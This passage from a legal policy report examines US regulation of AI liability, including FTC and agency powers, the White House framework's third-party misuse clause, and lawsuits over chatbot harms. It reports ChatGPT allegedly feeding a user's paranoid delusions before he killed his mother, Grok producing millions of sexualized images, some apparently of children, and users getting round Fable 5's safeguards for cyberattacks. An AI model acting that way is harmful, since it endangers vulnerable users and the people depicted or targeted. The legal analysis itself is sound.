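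The FTC has some precedent for treating poor security as an unfair practice. In 2015 a federal appeals court let it pursue the hotel group Wyndham after hackers stole customers' payment details. But in 2018 another appeals court threw out an order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the FTC had told it to maintain "reasonable" security without specifying what to do. An order that only required a developer to test its models safely might fail for the same reason. The FTC would have to specify the precautions, and it would need enough technical staff to choose them well.

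The FTC has been getting smaller. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Congress in May 2025 that he planned to cut the staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. In December 2025, the agency set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service.

Ferguson has nevertheless suggested that developers should be liable when an agent they instruct in a cybersecurity test hacks someone. He has also accused AI companies of frightening the public to get rules that would protect them from smaller competitors. These positions are compatible, because he can enforce existing law against large developers while opposing new rules. President Trump has similarly dismissed fears about AI as a hoax while maintaining that the government can use existing laws against companies that cause harm.

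The official who spoke to Reuters listed METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, among the organizations that would get FTC demands. The FTC Act mainly covers companies that operate for their own profit or their members' profit, so METR is more likely to be a source of evidence than a target.

### Medicine, hiring and finance

Other agencies regulate particular uses of AI. The FDA has the strongest power of this kind, because companies need its permission before selling many medical devices, including software that helps diagnose disease. It has authorized more than 1,000 devices that use AI.

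The FDA's power over a product depends on what the seller intends it to do. A company generally needs the FDA's permission to market an app for detecting skin cancer, but not to sell a general-purpose chatbot, even if thousands of customers upload photos of their moles to it. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to let more software that advises doctors go on sale without its review. The previous spring, the Department of Health and Human Services had announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said device reviewers would keep theirs.

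The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) can sue private employers that discriminate, whether a manager or a computer program rejects the applicant. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its hiring software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

Few employers would now write such an obvious rule. A more likely problem is a model that is never given an applicant's age or race but still rejects some groups far more often, perhaps because it was trained on a company's past hiring decisions. Lawyers call this disparate impact, and an employer can be liable for it without intending to discriminate. The EEOC has largely stopped pursuing such cases. It took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website in January 2025, and that September it told its offices to close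 most pending complaints based only on disparate impact. Rejected applicants can still sue, but many will not know that a model screened them or how it treated other applicants.

Financial oversight is spread across more agencies. The Center for American Progress' *How Agencies Can Deploy Existing Statutory Authorities To Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a chapter on each of nine federal bodies, from the Treasury to the credit union regulator. One of them, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can sue people who mislead investors. In April 2025 it charged the founder of a shopping app called Nate with raising more than $42 million by falsely claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers were completing them by hand.

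The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) enforces a law that requires lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender cannot avoid that duty by using a model too complicated for its own staff to explain. But in April 2025 the bureau's leaders tried to dismiss nearly 90% of its employees, which led to a long court fight. A month later they withdrew 67 guidance documents, including one on algorithmic scores that employers use to assess workers.

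Congress has not repealed the statutes behind these powers, so a later administration could enforce them more vigorously. The White House's preference for agencies with subject expertise is hard to reconcile with the cuts to some of those agencies.

### Industry-led standards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is a prominent example of the "industry-led standards" that the White House favors. It covers how an organization should manage its AI systems. The AI Risk Management Framework has a similar role, but it comes from a government agency, NIST, which published it the same year after consulting industry. No general federal law requires a company to follow either document.

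A voluntary standard can still matter in court, because in a negligence case other companies' practices are useful evidence of what reasonable care requires. Suppose most developers follow a published standard and test their models for advice on self-harm before release, but one developer skips the test. A family suing that developer could cite the standard to show that the precaution was practical and well known.

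Following the standard would help a developer's defense but would not guarantee success. The classic American case concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few tug owners supplied radios. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway in 1932, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If all the large AI developers agreed on a weak standard, a court could still find them all careless.

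A legislature can give standards more weight than this. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, offers a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable standard.

The FTC can also enforce voluntary promises indirectly. It has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow an international privacy program, on the ground that the claim deceived customers. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that advertises its compliance with a safety standard. It would not help against a developer that promises little or nothing. Walker observes that when leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House in September, its rules resembled what they were already doing.

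### Regulatory sandboxes

Standards add expectations in areas the law does not cover. A regulatory sandbox temporarily waives legal requirements, and in exchange the regulator usually sets conditions, such as limits on the number of users and regular reports.

Utah already has such a program for AI. In January 2026 it announced an agreement that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for certain common drugs, which normally requires a licensed clinician. Doctors review the first renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone. Officials can then learn whether requiring a clinician prevents many errors or mostly adds delay, which was hard to learn while the requirement was in force.

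The best-known federal proposal comes from Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. According to Cooper and colleagues, his bill would offer AI developers two-year waivers that they could renew up to four times, so a company could be exempt from a rule for ten years. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which Kratsios directs, would run the program.

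Cooper and colleagues expect sandboxes to benefit developers of applications in regulated sectors the most. That makes sense, since those developers face rules that could be waived. A waiver might help a company with an AI system for reading X-rays or assessing loans, but it would make little difference to the release of a general-purpose model, which is subject to few federal requirements.

### Who could stop the release of a general-purpose model?

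No federal agency has clear statutory power to approve or block a general-purpose model before its release. OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was halting the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests, but that was the company's own decision. CAISI, which has a staff of roughly 30 according to KEYT, can test such a model but cannot block its release.

The FTC might be able to block the release of a dangerous AI model. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets it ask a judge for an injunction against a company that is "about to violate" the law, so it could argue that releasing the model would be an unfair practice. It would have to persuade the judge that substantial injury to consumers was likely. It would also have to learn of the danger in time, and developers have no general duty to tell the FTC what they are about to release.

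A settlement is a more realistic way for the FTC to impose conditions. Its orders often last 20 years, and many require a company to maintain a security program that outside assessors check. If the current investigation ended in a settlement, Anthropic or OpenAI could agree to run specified tests before each release, with fines for skipping them. Settlements can also remove models. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures. A settlement would bind only the company that accepted it, and the FTC would first need a plausible case that the company had broken the law.

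The Commerce Department has come closest to stopping a release. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with additional safeguards. Within days the department intervened, citing reports that users could get around the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The Brennan Center reports that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, apparently after a tip from another company. The bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology.

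Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* describes the result as the government taking a commercial model offline without a formal process or prior notice to customers. An existing agency can therefore act against a frontier model very quickly. But export controls govern foreign access to technology, so they are much better suited to a model that could help a foreign hacker than to one that gives Americans dangerous medical advice. The department also acted only after the model was on sale.

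Lawyers have looked for other powers that the government might use before a model is released. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* finds several promising, including export controls, conditions on federal funding and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict transactions that involve foreign threats. A Lawfare article rejects that act as a basis for mandatory vetting of models, though both works consider the Defense Production Act a candidate. President Biden used that Cold War law in 2023 to make developers report their safety tests, but forbidding a release would be a much larger step. The Institute concludes that a robust oversight system would almost certainly need new legislation.

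An agency that tried to create an approval system without new authority from Congress would face serious legal trouble. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) identifies the limits on agency rulemaking as the largest obstacle to such a system. One limit is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress for any agency decision of vast economic or political importance. Deciding which frontier models may go on sale would probably be such a decision. The current administration has not tried to create an approval system. Its 2026 executive order on frontier models sets up a voluntary 30-day window for government testing before release and rules out mandatory licensing, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes government vetting, suspects that the process may still work like an "FDA for AI".

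An article in War on the Rocks warns that without a proper legal power the government will keep using "ill-fitting emergency tools". It recommends that Congress create a review body and a narrow emergency power to act on that body's findings. Officials would have to justify each restriction in writing and keep it proportionate and temporary, and the developer could challenge it in court.

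## What would the clause on third-party misuse protect developers from?

Families, cities and state attorneys general have gone to court, mostly under state law, over harm that people did with the help of AI models. The third-party clause would limit such cases if Congress enacted it, but how much depends on a few words that the White House did not define.

### What the words cover

On a narrow reading, "penalize" covers only fines and criminal sentences. This fits the distinction the Supreme Court drew between penalties and compensation in Kokesh v. SEC (2017). Under this reading, a family could still win damages for a death, though perhaps not punitive damages, which a jury adds to punish the defendant.

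On a broad reading, the word covers ordinary damages too, because a state pressures a company whenever its courts make the company pay. The Supreme Court accepted similar reasoning in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), when it held that a federal law barring states from adding "requirements" for certain approved medical devices also blocked a patient's lawsuit over a burst catheter. But a duty to pay damages is more easily called a requirement than a penalty, so the narrow reading fits the White House's wording better. Tran nevertheless paraphrases the clause as a rule against holding developers liable, and Congress could write it either way.

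Some court orders require a developer to act without imposing a fine or damages. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes claims of design defect and negligent entrustment, which means carelessly giving something dangerous to a person likely to misuse it. A California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order responded to the risk of a third party's crime, but it is hard to see as a penalty on OpenAI.

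"Third party" probably includes deployers as well as ordinary users. The word "developers" is harder to apply, because OpenAI both trains models and runs ChatGPT. If the clause protected OpenAI only as a trainer of models, a state could still penalize it as the operator of a chatbot.

"Unlawful" could mean only crimes, or also civil wrongs such as defamation. Either way, the clause would not cover harmful but legal conduct. Suppose a student uses an image generator to make a humiliating picture of a classmate. The developer could invoke the clause if the picture broke a state law but not if it was merely cruel, so the developer would have more protection when its user behaved worse.

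Another recommendation in the White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) covers part of that gap by advising states not to "unduly burden" the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it. This mainly protects users, but a developer could argue that a fine for allowing a lawful use burdens people who want to use AI that way.

The clause would not affect federal law. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that the framework praises, requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and the FTC could still enforce that duty. However, the clause would apply to state-law claims in federal court, where judges often decide such claims between people and companies from different states.

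### The conflict with generally applicable law

Part VII of the framework would let states enforce generally applicable laws "against AI developers and users". In part I, the White House says states should be able to enforce their own bans on child sexual abuse material "even where such material is generated by AI". Both provisions are in tension with the third-party clause whenever a state acts against a developer because of a user's crime.

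The clause creates little tension when the developer's own conduct breaks the law. If a company falsely advertises that its model refuses to write scam emails, a state can punish the false advertising whether or not anyone sends a scam email.

The conflict is sharpest with laws that punish helping someone else commit a crime. Florida's aiding and abetting statute treats a person or company that "counsels, aids, or abets" a crime as having committed it, as Forkast explains in an article on a proposal to apply the statute to AI. The statute applies generally and also covers the driver of a getaway car. But a developer convicted under it would receive a criminal penalty, and its guilt would depend on a third party's crime.

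Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility, according to Jones Walker's *Florida Weighs Criminal Liability For Developers* (2026). The framework's promise about general laws would allow a prosecution for aiding a user's crime, but its third-party clause appears to forbid one.

Courts often prefer a specific provision to a general one, which would favor the developer. Florida could answer that the promise expressly names developers and limits what federal law may preempt. One way to reconcile the clause with the promise is to read the word "for" to mean that a state could punish a developer for its own wrongdoing, such as knowingly helping a criminal, but not merely because a criminal used its model. The framework does not draw that distinction, so Congress would have to put it in the statute.

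### Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act

Congress has already passed two laws that protect companies from liability for what other people do. Section 230, from 1996, protects websites and other online services. A defendant usually has to show three things:

1. It provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information.
3. Someone else provided that information.

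If a customer posts a false claim that a restaurant poisoned a diner, the restaurant can sue the customer but usually cannot sue the review site, even if the restaurant told the site that the claim was false. Section 230 protects the site from civil claims under state and federal law, with exceptions for intellectual property, communications privacy and some claims over sex trafficking. It does not cover federal criminal charges, and states can still enforce laws that are consistent with it.

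A service can lose protection by helping to create the illegal material. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled partly against Roommates.com, a housing site that required users to state their sex and family status and then used the answers to filter listings. In 2021 the same court let the parents of two boys who died in a speeding car sue Snap. The parents blamed a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, so their claim concerned Snap's own design rather than a user's post.

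Generative AI fits this statute badly because the law protects a service from liability for information that someone else provided, and a chatbot writes its own answers. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI suggests that a product might have a plausible claim to protection if it mostly assembles other people's text, as search engines do in their snippets. A model that writes a new threat or draws a new image has a much weaker claim. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* adds that no law protects software in general from injury lawsuits, which people can bring unless a law specifically rules them out.

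AI companies also have reasons not to test in court whether Section 230 protects them. A radio host sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to an embezzlement scheme, and OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without relying on Section 230. Tran thinks AI companies fear a ruling that chatbot output is not speech, which would also weaken their free-speech defenses. The third-party clause would let them avoid that risk in some cases, because a developer would have to show only that a user broke the law, not that the user provided the information.

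### The 2005 gun law

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act is closer to the third-party clause because it concerns crimes committed with a product. Congress passed it after dozens of cities sued gun manufacturers over the costs of shootings. It bars civil actions against manufacturers and sellers of guns and ammunition for harm caused by "criminal or unlawful misuse" of the product by the plaintiff or someone else.

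The drafters settled several questions that the White House left open. The act lists the remedies it blocks, including damages, punitive damages, injunctions, fines and penalties. It defines unlawful misuse as conduct that violates a statute, ordinance or regulation. It applies in both state and federal courts. It also has six exceptions, which allow:

- a suit by a victim against someone convicted of transferring a gun while knowing that it would be used in a violent or drug crime
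- a suit against a seller for negligent entrustment, or for negligence based on breaking a safety law
- a suit against a company that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the violation caused the harm
- a suit for breach of contract or warranty
- a suit over a defect that caused harm in intended or foreseeable use, unless someone's deliberate criminal act made the gun fire
- enforcement of federal gun laws by the US Attorney General

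The third exception has mattered most. Families of children and teachers killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used it to sue the manufacturer of the killer's rifle under Connecticut's general law on unfair trade practices. They argued that the manufacturer's advertising had promoted criminal use of the rifle. The Connecticut Supreme Court let the claim proceed in 2019, and the families settled for $73 million in 2022. Some federal courts have read the exception more narrowly, to cover only laws that deal more directly with guns.

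Mexico tried to use the same exception in Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos. It alleged that American gun manufacturers had aided illegal sales by continuing to supply dealers who sold to drug cartels' traffickers. On 5 June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that aiding a crime requires taking part in it and wanting it to succeed. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales the manufacturers had aided, and knowing that some dealers would break the law was not enough.

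The decision interpreted the gun law and federal principles of aiding and abetting, so it does not control how Florida's courts read the state's statute. But its reasoning would help an AI developer that sells the same model to millions of people and knows only that some of them are criminals. It would help less if the developer had received repeated warnings about one user and kept serving that user.

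The White House's clause has no exception for a developer that knows about a crime, breaks a marketing law or sells a defective product. If Congress borrowed exceptions from the gun law, its choice of which to include would decide many cases. The exception for marketing violations could preserve a suit over a company's false safety claims. The exception for defects would not help a murder victim's relatives if Congress also copied the gun law's rule that a deliberate crime is the only legal cause of the harm.

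### When a design duty becomes liability for someone else's conduct

Tran asks where a duty to design a product safely turns into liability for what a user does with it. The question is hard for generative AI because the model and the user produce the result together. For example, a person who asks for a threatening letter has the motive and chooses the target, but the model writes the letter.

Her main example is California's Senate Bill 243, which since January 2026 has applied to companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can meet a user's social needs. An operator must have a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable measures to prevent sexually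 explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

Tran expects this law to survive the third-party clause. An operator with no crisis procedure has broken the law whatever its users do. The statute is also an easy case because it mostly concerns harm to the user, which seldom involves a third party's crime, and because it places its duties on operators, while the clause protects developers.

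Broader duties are more vulnerable. A state law might require AI companies to monitor conversations and adapt their safeguards as criminals change tactics. If a user evades the monitoring and commits a murder, the state could say it is fining the developer for weak monitoring, but the developer could argue that it is being punished for the murder. Tran predicts that states would respond by passing narrow rules that are easy to defend. This could make laws clearer but also discourage states from dealing with new dangers.

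One possible test is whether the developer could have broken the rule even if every user had obeyed the law. The test works fairly well for fines but badly for damages, because plaintiffs must prove an injury, and in these cases a user's crime helped cause the injury.

### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg lived with his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 he killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft that December, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). Soelberg's own estate filed a separate suit in federal court later that month, alleging that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him (Courthouse News).

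Neither suit had produced a public finding on OpenAI's responsibility by early December 2026. California Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) placed the Adams suit in a coordinated group of cases in San Francisco. The group had twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* reported that families there were still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. In the federal case, a judge refused in April to defer to the state proceedings.

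On a narrow reading, the clause would barely affect the Adams suit. The estate is a private plaintiff seeking compensation, and California is not trying to fine anyone. OpenAI could use the clause to object to punitive damages if a jury awarded them, but not to compensation for Adams's death.

A broad reading of the clause could end the suit against OpenAI, because Soelberg was a user, killing his mother was unlawful, and her estate wants OpenAI to pay for her death. The estate would reply that it is suing over OpenAI's own design of ChatGPT. That reply would succeed if Congress barred only liability "for" the user's conduct, but fail if Congress barred every claim in which a user's crime contributed to the harm. Microsoft might have less protection than OpenAI because the clause mentions only developers.

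The federal suit would be more likely to survive the clause. According to Daily Journal (2026), both suits include claims of strict liability, negligence and wrongful death, but the federal case focuses on Soelberg's suicide. Suicide is not a crime in Connecticut, so even a broad version of the clause would not clearly apply to it. Soelberg's estate could then seek damages for his death, even though the estate of the mother he killed could not seek damages for hers.

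The claim that ChatGPT fed his delusions also makes it less clear whether the clause would apply. A defendant who was too delusional to understand that a killing was wrong may have an insanity defense. The stronger the evidence that ChatGPT caused such delusions, the more strongly her estate could argue that the killing was not the free criminal choice the clause seems to assume. A statute would need to define unlawful conduct carefully to settle this.

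### Sexualized images made with Grok

The Grok cases involve the government penalties that the clause most clearly covers. Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. In December 2025, Grok offered image generation and editing to all users, many of whom used it to undress real people in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that about 23,000 of them appeared to depict children.

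Insurance Journal's *California Attorney General Issues Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) reports that California opened an investigation in January and ordered xAI to stop. Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern* reports that attorneys general from 35 jurisdictions also wrote to the company. They accepted that "bad actors" were involved but blamed the design of Grok, including its "spicy mode". Baltimore sued on 24 March, four days after the White House released the framework. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks civil penalties and an injunction under the city's consumer protection ordinance.

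Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their own consumer protection laws. Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, an order against further violations and any "ill-gotten gains", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). Oregon alleges that the companies misrepresented Grok's safety, hid known risks and acted unconscionably. It also claims Grok lacked standard precautions such as adequate testing before release and filters on requests and images.

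The company's response closely resembles the reasoning behind the third-party clause. It blames users who broke its terms and worked around its safeguards, and wants the authorities to prosecute them. AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026) reports that the company has also sued users in at least three federal cases.

Even a narrow reading of "penalize" would cover the civil penalties in these state cases, so the cases would depend on whether the company is being penalized "for" its own conduct or its users'. Virginia's claim that the company misled people about its safeguards would probably survive, since the alleged lies were the company's own. Claims about poor design are less secure. How violations are counted could also matter. A penalty for each misleading statement would punish the company's words, but a penalty for each image would grow with the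 number of users who made one. The request for an injunction would be easier to defend than either kind of penalty.

If Congress blocked all liability connected to a user's unlawful act, the design claims and claims by the people in the images could fail. The White House's promise to preserve consumer protection law would still strongly support the deception claims. Its promise about child sexual abuse material would also support the states, but would directly conflict with the clause if they tried to penalize Grok's developer for images that users had requested.

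The states could also argue that the company itself acted, because Grok produced the images and posted many of them on X in reply to users. If producing or sharing an image was itself illegal, a court might treat that as the company's own unlawful conduct. Other images showed adults in revealing clothes and may have been legal in some states. Where they were legal, the clause would not protect the company, although it might protect it over much worse images that were illegal.

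California's November suit against OpenAI accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The third-party clause offers little defense to the extent that the suit concerns OpenAI's own statements and development work. The framework's separate advice against state regulation of AI development would be a bigger obstacle to the suit.

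### The FTC's case against Rytr

The FTC has faced the same question under federal law. In September 2024 it brought a case against Rytr, whose AI writing service included a tool for generating customer reviews. A subscriber could type a few words and receive a detailed review describing experiences that nobody had reported. The FTC alleged that some subscribers had produced hundreds or tens of thousands of reviews. Its theory was that Rytr had supplied the means for others to deceive consumers, so it did not need to prove that Rytr had posted a fake review itself.

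This theory is much older than AI. In 1922 the Supreme Court upheld an FTC order against an underwear manufacturer whose labels exaggerated the wool content, even though shops sold the goods to the public. But those labels were false when they left the factory, while a review from Rytr became deceptive only if someone published it as a real customer's opinion. A subscriber might have wanted a draft to correct with true details.

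The commissioners split 3–2. Andrew Ferguson, not yet chairman, dissented, arguing that a tool does not become illegal because someone might use it for fraud. Rytr settled, and the final order in December 2024 barred it from offering a service that generates reviews. A year later, after a review that the AI Action Plan had called for, the FTC set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not shown that Rytr violated the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation.

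The third-party clause would not have stopped the Rytr case, because the FTC is a federal agency, but the reversal applied a similar principle to federal enforcement. Still, the reversal did not settle the matter in court, and a future FTC could try the theory again, perhaps against a company that more clearly knew of its customers' fraud.

### Should only the wrongdoer pay?

Supporters of the clause can argue that people should answer for their own crimes. A user who generates a fake nude picture of a colleague has chosen to do harm, while the developer may never have heard of either person. Most people would not make a kitchen knife manufacturer pay for a stabbing. If developers had to pay for every crime users commit with their models, they might refuse many harmless requests to avoid a few dangerous ones.

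Existing law offers some protection against that result, because a plaintiff who alleges negligence has to prove a duty of care and a sufficient causal link to the harm. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Stanford HAI notes that a developer could also argue that a user who deliberately bypassed its safeguards had broken the causal link between the model and the harm.

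But the law can also hold someone other than the criminal responsible for the harm a crime causes. In a 1970 case, a federal appeals court held a Washington landlord liable after an intruder attacked a tenant in a hallway. The landlord knew that crime in the building was rising and had let security decline. The landlord could have made the attack less likely, while the tenants could not guard the hallways themselves.

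Economists of law make a related argument, usually associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, that liability should often fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, because that gives them a reason to prevent it. Grok was producing about 190 sexualized images a minute, according to an estimate in Oregon's complaint. Police could not investigate them all, but one change to Grok's filters could have prevented many of them. Making only users liable may also leave victims without compensation, because a user may be anonymous, have no money, or have died, as Soelberg did.

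Under this argument, the developer is not responsible for every misuse. A company that runs its own chatbot can block a suspicious account, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download cannot fix the copies they have downloaded. A filter against sexual images of children barely affects honest users, while a ban on all questions about chemistry would greatly hinder them. Negligence law can take these differences into account case by case, but a broad version of the clause would end a claim before the court considered what the developer could have done.

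In the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits may also discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If employees predict a crime in an internal report, the report can become evidence against the company after someone commits it. Ramakrishnan therefore argues for strong regulation before harm occurs. This is an argument against relying on lawsuits alone, but it gives little support to the White House framework, which would limit state penalties without creating a new federal rulemaking body. A developer with less to fear from lawsuits may be more willing to look for dangers, but it would also have less reason to pay for fixing them.

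## What is wrong with "open-ended liability", and which lawsuits would it cover?

In many lawsuits against chatbot companies, the victim is the user and no third party has committed a crime, so the third-party clause gives the companies little help. The White House's warning against "open-ended liability" seems more relevant to these cases because it is about how to write child-safety law.

Liability can be open-ended because a statute sets no limit on how much a company pays, who can sue it or how long after the event they can sue. In 1931 the judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against making accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". A statute can also leave open what a company must do to comply. This probably worries the White House most, since it objects to ambiguous standards.

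### Enforcing a duty to protect minors

Alongside its warning, the White House asks Congress to require features to protect minors from self-harm and sexual exploitation. A chatbot might show a crisis hotline number and then keep discussing suicide with a 15-year-old. The hotline message is a feature, and it may reduce the risk a little. A court would have to interpret the statute to decide whether the message was enough.

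Congress could make the duty more precise by listing the required features. California's companion chatbot law does this in part. For example, it requires chatbots to remind minors to take a break every three hours, which a court can easily check. But a list covers only the dangers that legislators thought of, and a company can satisfy it with a feature that does little good. Congress could instead let the FTC write detailed rules and update them, as the agency does for children's privacy. That would fit the framework, which opposes creating new rulemaking bodies but not rulemaking by existing ones.

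Alternatively, Congress could keep the standard general but limit its consequences. It could let only public officials enforce the standard, cap damages, or presume that a company has complied if it followed a recognized safety standard. These limits would do more to reduce excessive litigation than to reduce ambiguity, because someone would still have to decide what the general standard required.

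A child-safety law with no general terms would be hard to write. The White House itself recommends "commercially reasonable" age checks, and if Congress put that phrase in a statute, courts would have to decide which checks qualified. The clause makes more sense as advice to use such terms sparingly than as a ban on them.

### The objection to vague standards

A developer with a duty to take reasonable care of minors can't always tell what that duty requires in a particular conversation. Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot what to say to a friend who has been hurting herself. The chatbot could offer advice, refuse to discuss it or urge the teenager to tell an adult, and experts might disagree about which is best. If the friend later dies and the case goes to trial, the jury sees the one conversation that ended badly and not the thousands in which the same answer helped. A jury in another state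 might reach the opposite verdict on similar facts.

Companies also have a reason to block more than the law requires, since a refusal is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a bad answer. In 2018 Congress made it easier to sue websites over sex trafficking, and Craigslist closed its entire personals section, including lawful ads. A chatbot company might similarly block all discussion of suicide with teenagers, including those who have nobody else to ask.

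Some companies withdraw from a market. Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, after several families sued. Whether that was a loss depends on how dangerous the conversations were, so a withdrawal alone does not show that the law went too far.

Aviation offers a clearer example of the harm from open-ended liability. Cessna stopped making small piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed lawsuits, some over planes decades old. In 1994 Congress barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna resumed production. The law made liability less open-ended by limiting how long it lasted, without changing the standard of care.

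Lyons (2025), in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes*, makes a different objection, that AI should not have its own liability rules. Lyons was writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, six months before the framework came out. Lyons argues that a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether the cause was a biased supervisor, a faulty spreadsheet or an algorithm. A law that singles out the algorithm gives employers a reason to keep the supervisor, even when the algorithm would be fairer and easier to test.

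Lyons's main example is Colorado's AI Act. A company that took all the steps in the act would gain only a presumption that it had used reasonable care, which an opponent could overcome with other evidence. Lyons also argues, as Kratsios did about state laws in general, that the cost of compliance favors large companies. Lyons prefers Utah's approach, under which a company that breaks consumer protection law cannot defend itself by blaming its AI.

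The article gives no figures on how many companies such laws have deterred, so the size of the effect is unknown. Its argument also supports only part of what the White House might want. Lyons would hold organizations responsible for negligence, fraud and discrimination under existing law, and most of the families suing chatbot companies rely on that kind of law. The principle that AI should not face harsher rules merely because it is AI also seems to rule out giving it gentler ones for the same reason.

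### A century of reasonable care

Supporters of a general standard can reply that "reasonable care" is vague on purpose. In 1916, fifteen years before his warning about accountants, Cardozo wrote one of the most important American decisions on product safety. Donald MacPherson was driving a Buick when a wheel with weak wooden spokes collapsed and threw him out. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but New York's highest court held Buick liable because a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

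No statute had specified which parts Buick had to inspect. Congress did not create a federal program of safety standards for new cars until 1966, and the car industry grew enormously before then. A general duty could also cover seat belts and airbags once they became practical, without a new law for each. Similarly, a list of AI safety features written in 2021 would probably not have addressed teenagers confiding in chatbots.

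A general standard can also be hard on plaintiffs. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. A plaintiff would then have to prove that the company was careless in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is difficult while the industry has few settled safety practices to compare the company's conduct with. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies toward better testing, as it has in computer security.

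The comparison with cars is weakest for products that communicate. A rule about a chatbot's answers might affect what people can read, unlike a rule about wheels, and American courts demand more precision from laws that restrict speech. The White House's concern about ambiguous content standards is therefore more justified than its concern about liability in general. How much more depends partly on whether a chatbot's output counts as speech, which was at issue in Garcia v. Character Technologies.

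### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in federal court that October. She said Google had helped develop the technology.

Character.AI argued that Garcia's suit was no different from the many failed suits over harmful music, films and games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). California courts rejected one such suit in 1988, brought by the parents of a 19-year-old who killed himself while listening to Ozzy Osbourne. Character.AI also argued that product liability law did not apply because its chatbot was a service, and that Garcia had not identified any legal duty the company had broken.

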